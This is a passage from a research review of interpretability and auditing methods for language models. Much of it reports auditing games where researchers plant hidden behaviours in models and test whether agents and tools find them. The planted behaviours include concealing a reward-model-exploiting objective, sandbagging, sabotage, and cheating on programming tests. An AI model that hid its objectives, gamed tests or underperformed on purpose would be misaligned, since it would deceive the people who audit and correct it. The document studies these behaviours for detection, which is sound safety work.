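2. A linear model predicts from these features how likely the language model is to begin with "I can't".
3. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers estimate how one training step on it would change the linear model's coefficients.

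One training example, for instance, paired "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal. As expected, it pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal. It also pushed a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

The second step is the weak point. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the linear model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. On two sets of only harmful requests, it scored 67.3% and 63.9%, compared with 62.6% and 50.0% for guessing the more common outcome. Because the third step explains changes in this linear model, even an accurate explanation may have little to do with the language model's decisions. The largest coefficient in favour of refusal usually belonged to a feature that was more active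 when the language model complied. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the way the linear model balances its coefficients.

They then removed fine-tuning examples whose main effect seemed to fall on the wrong features, and trained the model again. Automatic removal raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points over training on all 200 examples. When people reviewed the flagged examples first, the gain was 4.5 points, or nine of the 200 test prompts. The better model (84.0%) was still slightly less accurate than the original before fine-tuning (85.0%), although it refused far more of the harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues note that they trained each version only once and didn't remove an equal number of random examples for comparison. Without that comparison, which Chen, Luo and Pan did run, the gain could come from having fewer examples or a different balance of refusals.

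### When attribution methods disagree

Combining tools is harder when they contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often six input attribution methods disagree. They used several measures because people mean different things by disagreement. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one method might rank "France", "capital" and "is" highest, while another ranks "capital", "France" and "of" highest. Two of the top three words match, so their *feature agreement* is 0.67. No word has the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0.

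For a news article classifier, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Agreement was higher on data with only a few features. On images, two methods that scored regions had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Agreement between these two groups was poor, as expected, because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. For example, when $f = 10x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$, the two measures give different rankings, both correct. The gradient is 10 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first in sensitivity. Multiplying by the inputs gives 1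 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first in contribution.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) later generalized this point, arguing that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of altering the input and the same rule for determining the output when some inputs are missing. Most reported disagreements don't meet this condition. The paper's protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same parts.

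*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method hides a feature and how it divides up effects that several features produce together. For example, a method can replace a hidden word with a random one or with one that fits the rest of the sentence. If the features are correlated, the two replacements can produce different scores even when the model treats each feature separately. *GRANITE* then looks for groups of inputs on which the explanations agree.

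Agreement between attribution methods isn't always a good sign, because it may just result from how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that these methods agree about them, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that a developer can control.

Krishna and colleagues also asked people who use these methods how they handle conflicting explanations. Of 14 who had encountered conflicts in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. In a separate exercise, people repeatedly chose between two conflicting explanations, and about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better. An explanation chosen for that reason isn't independent evidence for the intuition.

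When methods do estimate the same quantity, averaging them can work well. A 2025 competition asked teams to find the circuits that language models use for given tasks. One team, whose entry is described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averaged the connection scores from three related gradient methods. The team also tried using gradient scoring in sequence with a method that prunes connections step by step. Both approaches beat the baseline. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the final version averaged all four sets of scores and did best on both of the competition's measures. All four methods scored the same connections, and the competition had a common standard for judging the result. A pipeline that joins retrieval, input attribution and ablation has no such standard, and its outputs can't be averaged because they measure different things.

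### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the place where an edit can change it. Investigators might assume this when they locate a fact before trying to change it, or when they treat a successful change as proof that they found the right place.

For the first step, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The investigator then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and checks how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is

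$$\frac{0.5 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.54 .$$

For the second step, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. In tests on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ROME did not work best in layers with a large tracing effect. It should have if causal tracing shows where to edit. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

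Tracing also explained little about the success of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. This suggests that its weak result with ROME was not just due to ROME working almost perfectly in most layers, which left little variation to explain. In the additional experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The connection was clearest when the editing task resembled causal tracing, with the same kind of noise added to the prompt.

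Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where information about the fact is present as the model processes the prompt, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can override it. Both results can be right, but a successful edit doesn't confirm the location that causal tracing found. Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing, since it had helped show that the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") matters, and ROME does work better at that token.

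Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a follow-up negative control in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on random heads usually had no effect. This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

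However, the procedure used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to design the edit, so the edit may have suited those heads better than others. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing random heads worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both worked nearly as well as training that could change all the heads. Among 24 heads picked at random, they found five where editing that head alone was equally effective, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. An investigator who edited only the selected heads would have seen a precise, successful intervention and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

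Causal tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used it on three prompts that a model completes with the location of the Eiffel Tower. It pointed to layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest caution in explaining one output by a single layer.

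Park and Jo (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that write by filling in masked tokens in any order. Causal tracing, a gradient method and switching off layers all pointed to the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits worked well in roughly the same region, but the best layers for editing didn't exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose them by measuring how well edits worked. Even in the right place, edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the editing method had prepared the model only for a completely masked answer. The model also has to continue from partly filled answers, and including these in the editing procedure restored much of the performance.

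Selecting individual neurons rather than whole layers may also help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects neurons for each fact and reports better edits than methods that choose a layer by causal tracing, with less damage to similar but unrelated facts. By Wang and Veitch's standard, this shows that the selection is useful for editing. Showing that those neurons store the fact would require finding that equally well-designed edits to other neurons fail.

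## Audits of models with planted behaviours

When researchers explain an ordinary output, they have no known cause to check the explanation against. If a pipeline attributes a Russian reply to badly translated training examples, they can't look up whether that is correct. Researchers can create a known cause by *planting* a behaviour. They train a model to do something odd, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and give it to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted. They call such a model a *model organism*. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on a simple version, models with secret words.

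Planted behaviours also make it possible to measure what a tool contributes. An investigator examines the same models with and without the tool, and the *uplift* is the difference in success:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{chat and tool}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{chat alone}).$$

The success rate without the tool matters because ordinary conversation with the model may be enough to find a planted behaviour. If an investigator finds 60% of planted behaviours both with and without a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder added nothing, even if its features look striking. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool's uplift, the difference between these two rates, but cautions that uplift on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

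### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a secret objective. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 systematic errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then taught it to exploit many of these errors without admitting that it was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, so a team that noticed only that it added chocolate to recipes would have found just a symptom.

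Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, so they could use sparse autoencoders and search the training data as well as run behavioural tests. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The three successes show that an investigation that combines tools can uncover something a model conceals, but four results are little evidence of which tool was responsible. The teams also couldn't repeat the game with different tools, because by then they knew the objective.

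AI agents can repeat such an audit, since each run starts without any memory of the last. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported an audit of the same model by an agent that could chat with it, use interpretability tools and search its training data. In one run, the interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model. This is a sensible way to combine two tools, because the conversation could have refuted the suspicion.

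A single agent found the hidden objective only 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Some improvement comes from making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed about 43% of the time, though someone still has to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones.

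Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to the agents' successes. This is some of the best evidence that combining tools helps, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game they used to test them. The search was also easier than usual because the documents that planted the objective describe it in plain words, whereas the training examples behind a natural fault rarely describe the fault.

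Such results can change when the same objective is planted in a different model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later planted it in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. In two behavioural tests, the original model revealed information about the reward model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant. The replica revealed almost nothing in either test.

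The researchers did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the replica exploited errors as different as unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. To find it, they added up each feature's activation over the prompts from one stage of the replica's training and examined the 20 most active features. However, they already knew which errors to look for, and in the original Llama model the feature mostly responds to technical text, including chemistry. They don't know whether it would have helped a team without that knowledge. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform on tests, gives reason for caution about this kind of evidence. Several tools looked promising in that study, but only after the investigators had learned which models were underperforming.

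### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents about a fictional AI that behaves that way. Further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, made all of them less likely to disclose the behaviour when asked.

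The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. The experiment ran each pairing of model and configuration 16 times, for a total of 11,648 runs. At the end of each run, the agent listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour.

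| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answering from a fixed opening, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
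| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use techniques that did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results, so the tools' advantage comes largely from trying many different inputs. The advantage also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Giving the model raw text to continue succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents, probably because this prompted it to reproduce that kind of document.

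AuditBench included five tools that use a model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which shows the tokens the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. On average, these tools helped with only one of the four groups of models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average effect of the five internal tools |
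| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Within a point of chat alone |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The rate for chat alone in each group comes from 224 runs and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two losses could be due to chance. The gain is less likely to be due to chance, but it is an average over tools of very different quality. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the best of the five. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit in any group.

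An average can hide large effects on particular models. One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder added. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs on the same model. Two of the automated prompting tools succeeded in 15, so finding the behaviour didn't require access to the model's internals.

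Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. The agent then tested how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs.

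The scoring allowed ten guesses, which is generous because someone who has to act on an explanation usually can't act on ten. It also didn't penalise false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included negative controls. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

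### When the right evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs, then gave the results to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether any result pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't make the agent more successful, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for it.

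Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without automated prompts, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, which have little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to check ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Similarly, steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

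The third difficulty is inferring the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. Yet agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Agents had the same difficulty without any internal tool. Petri's summaries described another model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

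The feature for programming formats looks like an obvious clue to someone who already knows about the cheating, but otherwise it is one entry in a long list and would also fit a model that is merely good at programming. A test in which the judge knows the answer therefore measures whether a tool's results are consistent with the truth, while an investigator needs results that rule out other explanations. Case reports have the same weakness when the investigators knew the explanation before they ran the tools, as with the geometry problem that Claude kept answering with 48.

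Sheshadri and colleagues point out that better agents may narrow the gap. But it remained in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues wrote that current internal tools, such as activation oracles, do not clearly help agents that investigate models.

### From a general tendency to a single output

In these audits, investigators look for what a model tends to do rather than why it produced a particular output. They may discover that a model favours Russia's interests, but that tendency may have nothing to do with a given sentence it writes about grain exports. They might also correctly trace one sentence to a few training documents without noticing the general pattern.

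AuditBench doesn't measure chains of tools either, because the agent never had more than one tool besides chat. Its results can't show whether a sparse autoencoder becomes more useful when followed by a search of the training data. Testing every pair of the 12 tools at the same scale would take another 59,136 runs.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to explaining single outputs, though they also tested one tool at a time. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed its own planted rule based on one to four of those facts, so the researchers knew which facts could affect its decisions.

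An AI investigator received ten cases with the model's decisions and one tool's results for those cases. It had to work out the model's decision rule, which a second language model then applied to 90 new cases. Some of the investigated models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some had learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some had learned no explanations.

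| What the investigator received besides the ten decisions | Truthful models | Models with false explanations | Models without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |

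With truthful models, asking the model to explain itself worked at least as well as any internal tool. With the other models, gradient methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Gradient methods helped more with identifying the right facts than with predicting decisions, because predicting a decision also required the investigator to guess thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough.

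Zhong and colleagues show mathematically why the baseline matters so much. Let $D$ be the decisions the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's own explanations, $W$ the tool's results, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $A$ is the accuracy of the best possible investigator with the given information, then

$$0 \le A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)} .$$

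$I$ is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the tool's results reveal about the decision beyond what the investigator already knows. If a tool only repeats what the investigator could have learned by talking to the model, $I$ is zero and so is the greatest possible gain. Such a tool can still appear to help if the investigator working without it asked poor questions. An ideal investigator's gain can't fall below zero, because they can ignore a useless tool. AuditBench's agent couldn't always do so, and it did worse with honesty steering than without it.

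The researchers also examined why most of the tools failed. For each case, they scored how strongly a tool's results pointed to each fact, then checked what the scores depended on. With the logit lens, which fact was being scored (colour or brand, for example) explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was processing the colour of the car, whether or not colour affected the decision. This is the distinction Hu and colleagues draw between information present in a network and information the network uses.

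This is a rare direct test of input attribution against a planted rule, and gradients did better on it than more elaborate tools. But a fact that appears in the rule may not affect every decision. If a car fails the rule on price, its colour may make no difference. A stricter test of explanations for single decisions would change each fact in turn and check whether the decision changed. The models were also small, and real prompts are seldom lists of ten labelled facts.

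### How the planting changes the result

Researchers can plant the same behaviour in many ways, and a tool that finds it in one model may miss it in another. To measure this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. Differences in what the tools found should then come mainly from how each model learned the behaviour rather than how strongly it showed it.

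On average, activation oracles led an investigator to the planted behaviour 41% of the time. The rate was 11% when the researchers built the behaviour into one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. They also trained 96 more models on text generated by models that had the behaviour or had been told to show it. When the model generating the text had learned the behaviour through training, the oracles succeeded on the models trained on that text 16% of the time.

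No training method consistently made the planted behaviours easiest or hardest for the tools to find. The ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Even rewriting the training data for the submarine models, with the behaviour and the methods unchanged, made the behaviour harder to find. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the one set of models where the researchers tried it. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy from before the behaviour was planted, which investigators of a natural fault often don't have.

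Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in other ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanations. Many had become worse at ordinary conversation, and in one example, a model asked to explain its decision wrote nothing. Such damage puts an investigator who relies on asking the model questions at an artificial disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to become more useful on those that regained the most general ability.

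They then planted medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B models. One set of models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third preferred low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator audited the 163 models that had learned their bias reliably. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

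Biases weren't always easier to find in less damaged models. A method related to the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage caused the differences.

The record of what was planted in a model can be wrong if the training fails to plant the behaviour or plants something extra. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. An investigator who finds nothing in a model that rarely shows its planted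 behaviour therefore hasn't necessarily failed. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, which may not have the same problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues found an unplanned behaviour in some of their models, which continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked. They traced it to training examples that mistakenly ended with a user's message instead of the model's reply, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who reported the invented messages would have described the model correctly but received no credit.

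## Tests on naturally occurring outputs

Researchers can test an explanation of an ordinary output by changing the prompt, even without a planted cause to check against. If a model wrote "Paris" because the prompt names France, it should write something else when "France" becomes "Italy". An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps a reader predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

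*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) separates two qualities that such an explanation needs: *generality*, which means a reader can use it to predict the model's output on other inputs, and *precision*, which means those predictions are right. "The model names the country's largest city" is general because it predicts an answer for every country, but it isn't precise if the model correctly writes "Canberra" for Australia.

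A reader might also predict correctly without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares the reader's predictions before and after seeing the explanation. Only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour, as uplift does in an audit. The test can't distinguish rival mechanisms that predict the same changes.

### How CHIVE investigates an output

Most earlier tests of this kind relied on causes that researchers had put into the prompt, such as a hint about the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that starts from odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and looks for the cause:

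1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has another model count how many show the behaviour. It repeats this with roughly 10 to 15 different edits, including some meant to refute its own ideas.
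4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported ones.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b.

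| Change to the prompt | Answers with the error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed (a, b) | 3% |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Names that still suggest limits (upper, lower) | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |

The error depends mostly on the two names appearing together, and little on the rest of the program. Several of these edits could have refuted this explanation, so it is much better supported than those in most case reports. The edits don't show where in the network the names have their effect, or which training texts led Gemma to predict a range between min and max.

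The researchers use only the measured results as ground truth, not the investigator's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these results into *claims* that a given edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between.

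The wide gap limits the effect of chance. A rate near 50% measured on 30 answers has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are still plausible because each comes from an edit the investigator thought worth trying.

Three filters then remove claims that have a vague mechanism, that fail when another agent repeats the edit, or whose edit changed more than one thing. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. A model that had not seen the results wrote the descriptions of the edits, so their wording can't reveal the answer.

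### Tools against the transcript alone

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline, it had only the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also call one of the tools up to five times. The models studied were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B.

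The table shows the results for Gemma, including replications with two other predictors. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
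| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The researchers varied how many calls Opus could make and how many tokens it could inspect per call. Across all these settings, the tools changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering, or with Gemma's claims before filtering.

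Poor prompts don't seem to explain the result. The researchers had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the natural language autoencoder's description of every token didn't help either.

### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools' results. In one case, Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but the code was an artefact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would give the same explanation if the surrounding decompiler output were removed. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never decompilers, which suggested that Gemma was relying on a memorised association. The predictor raised its probability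 for the claim from 0.25 to 0.72, and the claim was true.

In another case, the autoencoder misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. But Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor favoured the right answer when it had only the transcript (0.56), but favoured the wrong one when it also had the autoencoder's descriptions (0.32).

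The researchers searched the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements of cause for 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, and found one for only 3 (0.6%). Checking every token instead of just those the predictor had selected raised this to 1.2%. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first led to the second.

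Weaker clues were more common. The descriptions contained some support for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, such a clue would raise the probability that a claim was true from 50% to about 61%. But the predictor could usually get the same information from the transcript, and adding the clues to its predictions improved its score by only 0.001.

The tools also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Overall accuracy fell by about two points.

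Similar tools had helped in audits of models with planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that a planted behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word. An investigator can find it by looking for what doesn't belong. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, it doesn't stand out, and the investigator has to work out which of many visible concepts mattered.

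### Is the cause missing from the activations?

The information might not be in the activations, in which case better tools of the same kind wouldn't help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* raises this possibility after a related test on Qwen3-8B. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. When it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge read the autoencoder's description of the activation at the square and estimated whether the square had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they also ran the model without the square.

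An improved autoencoder, which read several layers and earlier parts of the text, did better on most of the paper's other tests but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't help either.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence that activations can contain information missing from their descriptions. In tests on two other models, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little about its effect from them. Descriptions from activation oracles and the logit lens didn't solve the problem. For hints, at least, much of the information seems to be lost when a tool turns the activation into words.

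Denamganaï also tested how well the descriptions convey what a conversation contains. A reader was given either the descriptions or the transcript and had to pick the true summary of the conversation from a set in which the others contained one or two false details. On the scoring scale, 0% was the reader's result when given evidence from a different conversation, and 100% was a perfect result. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the reader scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with more than 90% with the transcript. The reader could usually tell which conversation a description came from, so the descriptions conveyed the topic much better than the details.

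*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that activation oracles make things up and give vague answers, and that an oracle may appear to read a model's thoughts when it has only recovered the input text. The paper's improved training made the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable.

### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Defenders of these tools often argue that they help investigators come up with hypotheses, even if their results aren't reliable enough to confirm one. *Would this change your answer?* tests this argument on four published cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: the Russian reply, the ignored calculator, the planned rhyme and the recurring wrong answer. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. A judge checked where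 the published cause first appeared in each list.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian reply | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Recurring wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

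The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues appeared after both models' training data ended. In the rhyme case, the training data may still have included the finding, because Lindsey and colleagues had published it in 2025. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and may have emphasised the right details without meaning to.

Even so, the result weakens the case for crediting these discoveries to the tool. In the Russian case, an investigator could have asked a language model for explanations, seen "mistranslated training examples" near the top of the list, and searched the training data straight away. The tool may still have helped by making that explanation seem worth pursuing, but showing this would require measuring its uplift.

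The researchers expect that a leading model could usually produce a roughly correct explanation of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, finding a hypothesis is rarely the hard part, and a tool has to help an investigator choose between hypotheses, which is the skill the CHIVE test measures. The tools may be more useful for scanning thousands of transcripts for anything strange, but neither test covers that use.

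### What the test leaves out

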